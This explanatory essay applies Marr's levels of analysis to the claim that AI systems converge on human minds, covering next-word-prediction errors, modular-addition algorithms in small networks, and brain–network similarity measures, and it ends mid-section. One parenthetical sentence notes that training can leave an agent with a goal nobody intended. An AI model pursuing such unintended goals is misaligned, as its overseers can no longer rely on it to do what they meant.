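# Marr's Levels of Analysis and the Claim That AI Systems Converge on Human Minds

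## Marr's three levels and the argument from convergence

Marr's levels of analysis are three kinds of explanation for any system that processes information, such as a brain, a pocket calculator or a computer program. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why that is the right problem for it. The algorithmic level covers the representations the system uses to solve the problem (internal states that stand for something, such as a number or a position) and the procedure that transforms them. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision at MIT, developed the scheme. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) held that nobody completely understands such a system until they understand it at all three levels.

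Scientists still use the scheme, sometimes in fields far from the one it was made for. *Marr's Three Levels for Embryonic Development* (Brückner and Tkačik, 2026) applies it to the way patterns form in an embryo. The scheme also bears on whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to resemble human minds. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, sometimes develop internal features that look like features of animal brains, although nobody designed them to. Some writers infer that AI systems will share human biases, or even human motivations. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what kind of similarity the findings establish, and Marr's levels offer a way to examine this.

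### The three levels in a cash register

The levels came out of long discussions in the spring of 1976 between Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who was then in Tübingen. Poggio later recalled that they started from a paper he and Werner Reichardt had written on the visual system of the fly, which distinguished the levels of cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the organism. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, which Marr and Poggio wrote in 1976, listed four levels because it separated the mechanisms an algorithm uses from the hardware that realises them. *Vision* combines the two in a single level.

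Marr's worked example is a supermarket cash register. The register performs addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, such as 3 and 4 to 7. To explain why it adds prices instead of multiplying them, Marr examined the rules of shopping rather than the machine. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Someone who buys an item and returns it for a refund should end up having spent nothing. These are the algebraic rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and Marr took them to single out addition as the right operation.

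(Taken strictly as algebra, they don't quite. An operation that cubes two prices, adds the cubes and takes the cube root obeys all four rules, and would charge $1.26 for two one-dollar items. One more rule closes the gap, for instance that a further one-cent item always raises the bill by one cent. The form of the explanation survives: the register adds because fair billing has the structure of addition. But an explanation of this kind is only as good as its list of requirements.)

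The algorithmic level consists of the format the register uses for numbers and the procedure it uses to add them. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, as XXXVII or, in binary, as 100101. Decimal makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, binary makes it easy to see whether it is a power of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication hard. The procedure depends on the format. With decimal digits, the usual procedure is to add the rightmost digits first and carry whenever the sum exceeds 9, but this rule can't be applied to Roman numerals.

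The third level is the machinery that carries out the procedure. Older registers carry with gears, newer ones with transistors, and a child with a pencil may follow the same right-to-left procedure using neither. Marr's most extreme example was an unbeatable tic-tac-toe computer that two people built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set.

Each level underdetermines the one below it, because a single answer at one level is compatible with several at the next. Marr ran into this in his own research on stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the small differences between the two eyes' views. He and Poggio devised two algorithms in succession for the same computational theory, and they could not determine from the theory which one the brain uses. Most of the evidence on that question came from psychophysics, experiments on what people see and where their sight breaks down,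 and it counted against the earlier algorithm. Marr observed that different procedures tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits.

Although one level does not fully determine another, Marr described the levels as loosely coupled. He pointed out that a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, because biological wiring is easy to make and grows in three dimensions, whereas the computers of his day had about as many connections as logic gates. Procedures that do many things at once therefore suit brains better than they suited those machines.

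Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, complain that most commentators treat Marr's top level, the computational level, as a statement of what function a system computes and drop his insistence on explaining why it computes that function. On their reading, the reason lies in the system's surroundings. Their example is a brainstem network that receives signals coding how fast the eye is moving and sends out signals coding where the eye should point. The network computes integration, which sums a rate over time, because an eye's change of position is the integral of its velocity. A circuit that factorised numbers instead would leave the eye pointing in the wrong place. A household electricity meter also integrates, summing power over time, but for an entirely different reason, so it matches the brainstem network on only half of the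 computational level. A brain and an AI system can likewise compute the same function for different reasons.

Marr's levels also don't correspond to size. Bechtel and Shagrir distinguish levels of analysis from levels of organisation, in which organs are made of tissues and tissues are made of cells. One can ask what a single neuron computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what parts carry out that procedure, just as one can for the whole brain.

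### Neural networks in brief

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. Programmers set the weights by training the network rather than choosing them by hand. Training usually starts with random weights, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, scores the output, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that improves the score. What the score measures is called the training objective. For the large language models behind chatbots, the main objective is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it.

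*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts the training objective at the computational level, the representations and processes the model has learned at the algorithmic level, and the units and weights at the implementation level. The paper points out that people understand the objective well because they wrote it, while the solution that training finds sits in billions of weights and is very hard to interpret. This gives the computational level an unusual role in AI, since nobody has a written objective for a brain.

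Much of the evidence for likeness between networks and brains comes from comparing receptive fields. A visual neuron's receptive field is the region of the scene where light affects the cell's firing, together with the pattern of light there that excites or inhibits it. Some retinal cells, for example, have a circular field with an excitatory region and an inhibitory one. A network unit's receptive field is likewise the part and pattern of the input that drives it. Marr used receptive fields to make his case for the top level. He argued that studying the wiring can show how a retinal cell comes to respond as it does, but that explaining why its field has that shape requires the mathematics of what can be extracted from an image.

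### The argument from convergence

Convergence here means that systems of separate origin become similar because they face similar demands, not because one copied the other. The usual example from biology is sharks and dolphins, which both have streamlined bodies because both have to move fast through water. The argument from such findings to claims about AI minds has four steps.

1. Brains and AI systems face similar demands.
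2. They have developed similar internal features.
3. Similar internal features indicate similar minds.
4. So one can expect human biases, or human motivations, in AI systems.

The standard evidence for step 2 comes from edge filters and grid cells. An edge filter is a unit or neuron that responds most to a brightness boundary of one orientation at one place in an image. A grid cell is a neuron that fires when an animal is at any of a set of places that form a hexagonal lattice. Researchers have reported counterparts of both in trained networks.

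Few people write the argument out in full. Jacob Cannell, who says he has argued since 2015 that brains and deep-learning systems are essentially alike, comes close. Language models, in his view, learn much as the cortex does and converge to the same internal representations, and in the next breath he adds that they "acquire the same human cognitive biases and limitations". (He does not think that this makes them safe. He also relies on the fact that language models train on human writing, and that is closer to copying than to convergence.)

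The trouble with the argument is that the word "similar" applies to different things at different steps, and the wording doesn't mark the change. In step 1 it applies to the problems that two systems solve, which puts it at the computational level. In step 2 it applies to representations, usually the receptive fields of some units in one part of a network. By step 4 it applies to how a whole system judges, or what it is disposed to bring about.

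The change matters because a match in representation and procedure is weak evidence about purpose. A cash register that totals groceries and a pinball machine that keeps score could have identical adders, down to the number format and the carrying rule. Someone who examined only the adders would learn a great deal about how the machines work but almost nothing about what they are for. A claim about motivations is much closer to a claim about purpose than to one about number formats.

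The inference to shared biases is stronger than the inference to shared motivations, provided that the feature the two systems share is the one that produces the error. For example, a cash register that stores prices as binary fractions cannot hold ten cents exactly, and over many bills the tiny discrepancies can add up to a wrong total. A register that works in decimal digits does not make these errors. If two registers share the binary format, it is reasonable to expect the same errors from both.

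Similar errors do not establish a shared procedure either. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, gave probability judgements that broke the rules of probability in a pattern resembling the human one. This resemblance in output is a reason to look for a shared procedure, but two procedures with nothing in common could also produce it.

Step 3 hides the shift between levels because "similar minds" doesn't specify one. A similar problem arises in neuroscience with the Bayesian brain hypothesis, the idea that the brain represents probabilities and revises them by the rules of probability theory. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* accuses the hypothesis's defenders of moving between Marr's levels without committing to any, so that evidence against the hypothesis at one level never counts against it. The paper also argues that appeals to Marr's framework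 help to hide this movement. Anyone who cites Marr therefore still has to state the level each time.

### Whether the levels are useful at all

*A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* describes agreement on the value of Marr's framework as widespread but not universal. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* argues that there are good reasons to question whether "levels" refer to anything real. In 2024, the *Journal of Physiology* published a debate in which Máté Lengyel defended the levels and Jonathan Pillow, a Princeton neuroscientist who had taught them for years, argued against them.

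In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, Pillow (2024) mainly objects that the framework favours the computational level at the expense of the other two. Marr called this level critically important, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to "trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". Pillow thinks this was bad advice. Starting from the problem has worked when the problem was easy. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears, long before anyone had evidence that such circuits exist. But for hard problems such as recognising objects, Marr's own proposals turned out to be dead ends, and networks that learn from large sets of images overtook them. Pillow adds that grid cells were discovered from data, and that nobody had predicted them by analysing the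 problem.

Bechtel and Shagrir gave the best reply nine years earlier, to other critics. Each level explains something that the other two do not, and research can start from any of them. Facts about the environment narrow down which algorithms could work, but so do facts about the available components. A known algorithm can also lead researchers to look for what it exploits in the environment. Bechtel and Shagrir concede that Marr was too optimistic in thinking that the relevant facts about the environment are always apparent, and that an intuitive idea of the task may be wrong.

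This seems right, and it leaves Pillow with a good case against Marr's advice on where to begin, but not against the distinction between the questions. His own example helps to show that the distinction holds. Recordings from animals revealed that grid cells exist, and researchers then still had to ask what an animal gains by having them.

Pillow also argues that the levels cannot be separated in living things as they can in digital computers, where one can discuss a sorting procedure without mentioning the chip. In a neural network, the pattern of connections and the learning rule are often fundamental to what the network can compute. If he is right, this coupling would both support and weaken the argument from convergence. A match at one level would be stronger evidence of a match at another, but the physical differences between brains and chips would also be a reason to expect differences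 at higher levels.

Pillow's remaining objection is that the number three is arbitrary and that many kinds of research fit none of the levels. He notes that Marr once had four levels and that Poggio's later additions bring the total to seven. He also asks where recurrent neural networks (networks whose activity feeds back into itself) belong, and finds that one could argue for any of the three levels. This objection has some merit. Ku and colleagues count units and weights as implementation, but a unit in a language model is a number that a chip computes, so one could equally count the units as part of the algorithm and the chip as the implementation. Comparisons between brains and networks can go wrong when one author calls "implementation" what another calls "algorithm". Authors can avoid this by stating which parts of the network they are comparing with which parts of the brain. Pillow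 says that he is reacting to over-enthusiasm, and he objects to the levels as the default framework for neuroscience but does not want to banish them.

Sorting claims about brains and AI requires much less of Marr's framework than neuroscientists have relied on. We only have to accept that "they solve the same problem" and "they use the same procedure" are different claims that need different evidence, and that neither means "they have the same kind of parts". We don't have to start at the top level, believe that the levels are independent, or insist on three. "Similar demands" is a claim about the problems that brains and AI systems solve, which we test by asking what each computes and why. "Similar internal features" is mostly a claim about representation, and finding an edge filter in both systems doesn't show whether the procedures around it match. "Similar minds" has no definite meaning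 until someone picks a level, so a writer who goes on to predict biases or motivations should pick one first.

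## Convergence in the problem solved (computational level)

Two systems converge at the computational level when they compute the same function, mapping the same inputs to the same outputs, and when that function is right for both for the same reason. A household electricity meter and the brain's eye-position network meet only the first condition.

A language model and a person can give the same answer for different reasons. A model trained on enough text will complete "17 + 34 =" with 51, and a cashier adding the same two prices will also get 51. The cashier needs 51 because that is what the customer owes, whereas training favours 51 because it is what usually comes next in text. If the sum were wrong in most of the training text, training would favour the wrong answer, but the customer would still owe 51.

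Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, applies Marr's levels to brains and AI in a slide from *What is the Relationship Between Biological Brains & AI?*, by the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. She describes the computational level as by definition "the same for brains and for AI systems solving the same problems", and treats similarity between their algorithms as the interesting empirical question. Her remark is true by definition, so it doesn't help anyone find out whether a brain and an AI system are solving the same problem. She then asks what happens when brains and AI systems do the same task, but a task isn't quite the same as a problem. An experimenter can give one task to two systems that developed to solve different problems. Whether the two systems solve the same problem is therefore also an empirical question, and it comes before the question of whether their algorithms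 are similar.

### How finely to describe the problem

"Predict the next input" describes what a language model does and arguably what the cortex does, but very little follows from a description that broad. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Embers of Autoregression* with two related birds. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later, while the scrub jay relies much less on buried food. Both solve the problem of finding food, but only the narrower description, finding seeds they buried months ago, gives a reason to expect nutcrackers to do better on tests of spatial memory, which they do.

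McCoy and colleagues borrow a fuller way of stating a problem from the psychologist John Anderson, which specifies the system's goal, the environment in which it pursues that goal, and the limits on its computing. For a standard language model, the goal is to predict the next word, the environment is text from the internet, and the limits are those of a particular kind of neural network. "Predict the next input" specifies only the goal. A cortex gets its input from the senses of a moving body and computes with living cells, so its likeness to a language model mostly disappears once we include the environment and the limits. People also have many goals besides predicting words, although McCoy and colleagues think that word prediction probably plays some role in human cognition.

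A description can also be too detailed. No two people have heard the same sentences, so if the environment is described in enough detail, even twins solve different problems. How much detail to include depends on what one wants to infer. Someone who expects people and language models to share a particular error needs a description specific enough to predict that error but still true of both.

### The training process and the trained network

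Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, apply Marr's levels to DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. At the computational level, DQN's goal is to choose actions that maximise its score. Its algorithm is Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and its neural network counts as implementation. But the network includes a visual system with its own computational-level goal, which is to turn images into a compact description that stays the same when things shift position. They also consider the complaint that DQN doesn't really know what a ball or a paddle is. The problem could lie in the goal, which isn't defined in terms of objects, or in the network, which may represent them badly, and each would need a different answer.

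With a trained network there is a further choice to make, because one can analyse either the training process or the network that comes out of it. Training adjusts the weights, and the finished network then turns inputs into outputs with the weights fixed. Knowing the training objective tells us what the process was selecting for, but not exactly which function it produced. Training can stop short of the best solution, and different functions can earn the same score on the training examples. (An agent can even end up with a goal that nobody intended.)

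Ku and colleagues place the training objective at the computational level. This is right for the training process, but for the finished network it is a hypothesis, though often a good one. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* argues from the objective that a next-word predictor's internal states should hold whatever summary of the earlier text is sufficient for predicting the rest. It reports that the models' states do encode this summary in settings simple enough to work out what it is. McCoy and colleagues explicitly study the training process, describing their approach as "analyzing the factory in which the box was produced".

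Comparisons with people must also distinguish training from the finished network. Training corresponds to evolution together with a lifetime of learning, and the finished network corresponds to an adult with the resulting abilities. Comparing a model's training objective with an adult's performance on a task therefore mismatches the process that produces one system with the behavior of another, finished system.

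### What a good test score leaves open

Researchers can't read a large network's function directly from its weights, so they sample the function by testing it. But a test shows only what the network does on the inputs tested. For example, a pupil who answers 0 when given 0 and 4 when given 2 may be doubling or squaring.

McCoy and colleagues give the realistic example of rot-13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. The obvious test is to have a model decode many encrypted ordinary sentences, which are by definition probable. A model that fails on improbable sentences could pass this test easily, and the testers would conclude that it had mastered the cipher.

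Agreement with people on right answers is particularly weak evidence that an AI system developed to solve the same problem they did, and comparing errors is more informative. Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so any two systems that do well will mostly agree, even if they developed to solve different problems.

### Embers of Autoregression

McCoy, Yao and colleagues, in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the version published in 2024, tried to predict a model's errors from its training objective. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-word prediction.) They treat a language model as looking for the most probable output given its input. By Bayes' rule, that is the output with the highest value of

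P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor, P(input | output), is how well the input fits a candidate output, and the second is how probable the output is as text. When a model decodes a cipher, only one message fits the letters, so the first factor should be zero for every other message and the second should make no difference. But a model that learned the cipher from examples will estimate the first factor imperfectly. It will give several messages a value above zero, and the more probable text then has an advantage.

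One of the test messages decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model estimates the fit to be nine times higher for "owl" than for "own", but that "own" is a thousand times more probable at the end of that sentence. The combined odds then favor "own" by more than a hundred to one. GPT-4 did answer "own". McCoy and colleagues analyze the problem and do not claim that models compute the two factors separately. A model could behave this way by some other procedure.

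"Embers of Autoregression" tested five models on eleven tasks, including reversing a list of words, counting, sorting, and decoding ciphers. A simple fixed procedure can solve most of them. To vary the probability of the answer, the paper used sentences from a news service, the same sentences with some words replaced by unlikely ones of the same length, and those altered sentences shuffled into nonsense. Someone who decodes a cipher letter by letter could do equally well on all three kinds. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one.

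The gap was even larger for counting. According to Ku and colleagues, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30, but only 17% of the time when there were 29. This is probably because people write "30" much more often than "29". When GPT-4 counted words, its accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the correct number appears in text than with the number's size (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.70, respectively).

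How common the task was also mattered. In the 2023 version, GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. Sorting backwards was not hard in itself, since GPT-4 scored 82% on putting numbers in ascending order and 80% on descending order, which text mentions about equally often.

These results come from an old model, the June 2023 release of GPT-4, and mostly from prompts that did not ask it to work step by step. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for such models than others, not that the models can't do them. When they asked for step-by-step work on ciphers, accuracy rose but the gaps remained.

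McCoy and colleagues tested no people, so they have no human results to compare with the models' results. They suspect that people are less sensitive to probability on such tasks, though still somewhat sensitive. They also concede that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour probable answers. The errors are therefore consistent with several problems a system might be solving, including next-word prediction, and we know which one applies only because we know how the models were trained.

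### Later tests on reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was given extra training to reason through problems before answering. This training used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the experiments on a preview version of o1. The model did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

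The gap between common and rare tasks almost closed. o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the second-letter version. When all the words to be sorted began with the letter i, which makes sorting harder, it again did better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. McCoy and colleagues would expect these mixed results from a system trained to reason and, most probably, also to predict text. That seems reasonable, although OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training, and o1 may differ from GPT-4 in other ways that matter.

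Two papers from 2025 give some hints about other reasoning models. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 decoded ciphers, but their output often expressed doubt about the answers because the decoded text made no sense in English. This looks like a weaker form of the same pull towards probable text, since DeepSeek-R1 still reached the right answer. *CipherBank* reports that models made many errors in decrypting names on two of its harder ciphers. This also fits, because names are difficult to guess from context, but a count of errors by type can't separate improbability from other things that make names hard. None of these figures describes the models of late 2026. The o1 preview is two years old, and a model that gets every item right would show no gap in accuracy.

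### Testing whether a person and an AI system solve the same problem

To test whether a person and a language model solve the same problem when they count letters, researchers should begin with at least two descriptions of the problem that predict different errors. If the problem is to report how many letters there are, errors should become more common as lists get longer. If it is to produce a likely continuation of the text, errors should be most common when the correct count is a number that people seldom write.

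People and the model then have to count the same lists under comparable conditions, so that a person with a pencil isn't compared with a model that has to answer at once. McCoy and colleagues recommend using the training objective to find out where the model has trouble, and only then testing whether people have trouble in the same places, because tests designed for people tend to miss errors that people don't make. If human accuracy declines slowly between 28 and 32 while the model's jumps at 30, the two are computing different functions, even if their average scores are identical. If people also do better at 30, which is plausible because people favor round numbers, the result is consistent with the convergence claim.

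Average scores hide most of this, so humans and models should be compared item by item. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) did this for everyday reasoning with 42 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), scoring how strongly each model favoured an answer on each item. Human accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in that score, and the figure barely changed after controlling for how common the wording was. The same items therefore tend to be hard for both humans and models, and not merely because of unusual wording. This is evidence of some overlap between the functions that humans and models compute, but the functions could still differ greatly.

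When a question has no single right answer, the whole spread of answers matters. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compared human and model judgements of how likely things are. Even the pooled answers of all its reasoning models matched the human answers less well than people's answers matched each other's. Agreement between people is the right standard because it would be unfair to expect a model to agree with people more than they agree among themselves.

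All of this concerns which function is computed, and the reason for computing it needs separate evidence. Researchers can change the demands on a model. For example, they could train one on text in which "29" is as common as "30" and see whether the gap in counting closes. They can't retrain a person this way, but they can compare people whose work or schooling made different demands on them, much as biologists compared the nutcracker with the jay. If the same change in demands shifts the errors of both people and models in the same direction, that is good reason to say they solve the same problem on that task.

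## Convergence in representation and procedure (algorithmic level)

Marr's algorithmic level covers both representation and procedure, and two systems that solve the same problem can share the first without sharing the second. Suppose two people add 47 and 38 on paper. One adds 7 and 8, writes down 5 and carries the 1. The other adds 40 and 30, then 7 and 8, and then adds 70 and 15. Both use decimal digits and get 85, but only the first might forget the carried 1 and answer 75.

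Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, divide research on the insides of neural networks into semantic interpretation, which identifies the properties a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which identifies the operations it performs on those representations. They point out that without some interpretation, Marr's second level applies to a trained network only trivially, with its lists of numbers as the representations and all of its arithmetic as the algorithm. Most reported similarities between brains and networks are semantic. For example, finding units that resemble grid cells doesn't show how a network updates its estimate of position.

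### Weak and strong equivalence

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways a computer model can match a person. A model and a person are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. The people adding 47 and 38 are weakly equivalent as long as they all add correctly. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Pylyshyn held that a model must be strongly equivalent to people to explain how they think.

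Psychologists can't observe a mental procedure directly, so they infer it from side effects such as response times. A child who works out 8 + 5 by counting up from 8 should take longer than on 8 + 2, because there are more steps. A child who remembers both answers should take about the same time on each. Errors also provide evidence about the procedure. Ku and colleagues give the example of remembering several coloured shapes. Processing the shapes in parallel is quick, but items that share features can interfere with one another. If someone sees a red circle and a blue square and then reports a blue circle, that is the kind of error we would expect from parallel processing.

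A single result of this kind rarely shows which procedure a child is using. The child who remembers the answers may also be slower on 8 + 5 because they have practised it less. Researchers therefore look for a procedure that predicts both the times and the errors across many variations of a task.

Response times have no exact equivalent in language models, because a standard model runs through the same layers for every token. The closest substitutes are the number of reasoning tokens a model writes (o1-preview wrote more on the rarer acronym task) and the layer at which an intermediate result appears. But researchers can record every unit of a network and alter any of them, which for small networks is sometimes enough to work out the full procedure.

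### Two procedures on one circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps round, as on a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. (Twelve itself counts as 0.) In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59 and described two procedures that such networks might use: the Clock, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found, and the Pizza, which was new.

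Both procedures start from the same representation, in which the numbers 0 to 11 are evenly spaced around a circle. The number t is at an angle of 30t degrees, and the network stores it as the coordinates (cos 30t°, sin 30t°).

The Clock adds the angles. The number 10 sits at 300 degrees and 3 sits at 90, which makes 390, and 390 degrees is the same direction as 30, where the network finds 1. Since the network holds coordinates and not angles, it has to go through trigonometry. With A and B for the two angles,

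cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

so the network must multiply coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other. It then gives every candidate answer c a score, which is highest when c is correct:

Clock score = cos(30°(a + b − c))

The Pizza averages the two points instead, which gives a midpoint somewhere inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one straight line through the centre. For sums equal to 1, the line runs at 15 degrees, and the midpoints of 10 and 3, of 0 and 1, and of 5 and 8 all lie on it. There are twelve possible sums and therefore twelve lines, and the network has to find the nearest one, much like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. Both ends of a line stand for the same answer. To treat them alike, the network needs only absolute values, which discard minus signs and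 which ordinary network units compute easily. The resulting score is approximately

Pizza score = |cos(15°(a − b))| × cos(30°(a + b − c))

This is the Clock score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. When two numbers are opposite each other, that distance is zero, so every candidate answer gets the same score.

| Sum | Answer modulo 12 | Clock: combined angle | Pizza: midpoint's distance from the centre |
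|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 30° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 390°, the same as 30° | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 | 0 | 360°, the same as 0° | 0 |
| 10 + 4 | 2 | 420°, the same as 60° | 0 |

The points for 9 and 3 have the same average as the points for 10 and 4, although the two sums have different answers. The Pizza therefore can't solve either sum with one circle, but the Clock can.

Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that come close still give weak scores. The trained networks used several circles with different spacings, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle were closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues also found extra circles with doubled spacing, and the trick works for 12 as well. At 60 degrees per step, 9 and 3 both land at 180 degrees. The point across from them is at 0 degrees, where the original circle has 0. Likewise 10 and 4 both land at 240 degrees,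 and the point across is at 60, where the original circle has 2. (In the trained network these extra circles had little effect on the final answers. They may have mattered more early in training.)

Both kinds of network can reach 100% accuracy, so Zhong and colleagues used other measures to distinguish them. If a network averages, its score for the correct answer should fall as the two inputs approach opposite points, and in one of their two main networks it did. An average also responds equally to a small change in either input. On a scale where 100% means that small changes to the two inputs have identical effects, this network scored 99% and the other 33%. When they cut the first network down to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula for about 75%. Its accuracy with one circle fell to 33% overall and to zero at certain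 differences between the inputs. Psychologists get the same sort of evidence from human errors.

The two networks learned the same task and differed mainly in their attention. Attention is the part of a transformer, the design behind most language models, that moves information between positions in the input. It can also multiply, which the Clock requires. The Pizza-like network had its attention fixed at a constant. When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased attention across a series of networks, the networks switched from showing signs of the Pizza to showing signs of the Clock at a fairly sharp threshold. The task and the training objective therefore did not determine the procedure on their own. They did not always determine the representation either, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly placed the numbers on circles.

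### When two procedures count as the same

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract procedure. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one replace a sum with several smaller ones. To add 10 and 3 modulo 12, for example, one can find the total's remainders after division by 3 and by 4, which are both 1. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 1, so the answer is 1.

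Because 59 is prime, the networks can only approximate this. On each circle, a unit responds to a band of neighbouring answers. Each circle arranges the numbers differently, so its bands group them differently, and only the correct answer gets strong support from all the circles. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found about that many in networks of several designs. They compare the abstract procedure to breadth-first search, which explores a network of links by visiting all of a point's neighbours before going further out. Breadth-first search is the same algorithm however a programmer stores the list of points.

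In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the trained networks do not differ much. They examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, looking at the signals that reach the first layer of units after attention. In both networks, these signals formed the flat disc of midpoints that the Pizza predicts, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. The same pattern held across hundreds of networks that they trained themselves. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

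That is strong evidence against the original description of the Clock networks. The two kinds of network still aren't identical, since the measurements of Zhong and colleagues separated them, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call them "nearly" the same. They also count a third design as part of the same family, because the disc of midpoints is a flattened version of the shape this design produces. But the third design keeps the positions of both inputs instead of averaging them, and someone else could reasonably regard that as a different procedure.

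Whether two networks share an algorithm therefore depends on the level of detail. Hardly any two trained networks do if we include every weight, but all the successful ones do if we include only the fact that they add modulo 59, which merely restates weak equivalence. As with descriptions of the problem, the useful level in between depends on what we want to infer. The abstract procedure of McCracken and colleagues is too coarse for predicting errors, because it doesn't show that an averaging network with one circle will fail on 9 + 3. On paper, the Clock and the averaging procedure start from the same circle but fail on different sums, whether or not any trained network uses the Clock. So finding the circle in two systems isn't enough to predict shared errors.

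### Measuring similarity between brains and networks

Nobody can yet write out a brain's procedure for recognising a face the way Zhong and colleagues wrote out the Pizza algorithm. Researchers who compare brains with networks mostly measure representational alignment, the similarity between two systems' internal activity when given the same inputs. There are two common ways to measure it.

The first uses regression. Researchers show the same images to an animal and a network, and then look for weights that predict a neuron's firing from the network's units:

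predicted firing = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ to uₙ are the activities of the units and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. The researchers fit the weights on some of the images, then measure how well the predictions correlate with the real firing on the rest.

Representational similarity analysis avoids matching units to neurons. For every pair of images i and j, it measures how differently a system responds to them:

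d(i, j) = 1 − r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where xᵢ is the pattern of activity that image i produces and r is the correlation between two patterns. With 100 images there are 4,950 pairs, so each system yields a list of 4,950 numbers. The similarity score is the correlation between the two lists:

score = corr(d in the brain, d in the network)

A high score means that images that produce similar activity in one system tend to produce similar activity in the other.

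Neither method identifies a procedure. Suppose we show the numbers 0 to 11, one at a time, to a Clock and a Pizza and compare the distances between their internal states. (With only two coordinates, ordinary distance makes more sense than correlation.) In both, 0 is close to 1 and far from 6. The two lists of distances match perfectly, as do the results of regression from one system to the other, yet the Clock goes on to multiply and the Pizza to average.

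Measurements at a later stage, after the two inputs have been combined, would reveal a difference, because 9 + 3 and 10 + 4 then occupy separate points in the Clock but the same point in the Pizza. But it is hard to know which stage to measure in a brain, and a low score would show only that the procedures differ at that stage, not what either of them does. A high score is also ambiguous, because a network could predict a neuron well while doing a great deal that the brain doesn't, and regression doesn't penalize the extra activity.

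A related difficulty arises with probes, small programs that researchers train to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activity. Davies and Khakzar warn that a sufficiently powerful probe may learn the task itself, so its success is partly due to its own learning. In an extreme case they describe, a language model learns to write captions from the output of a fixed image network. The language model could be called a probe, but its success wouldn't show that the image network knows how to write.

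*A mathematical framework for bridging Marr's levels* (Meunier and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) concludes that existing comparisons have found similar representations, but that identifying a brain's computations also requires a rigorous theory of what it means to carry out an algorithm. Large surveys of alignment between brains and networks also mostly provide evidence about representation.

### Testing a procedure by intervention

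A better way to test a claim about procedure is to change an intermediate step and see whether the output changes as the procedure predicts. Causal abstraction formalizes this test. A researcher writes down a proposed algorithm, including its intermediate results, and hypothesizes which part of the network's activity corresponds to each result. The researcher then replaces one of those parts with the corresponding activity from another input.

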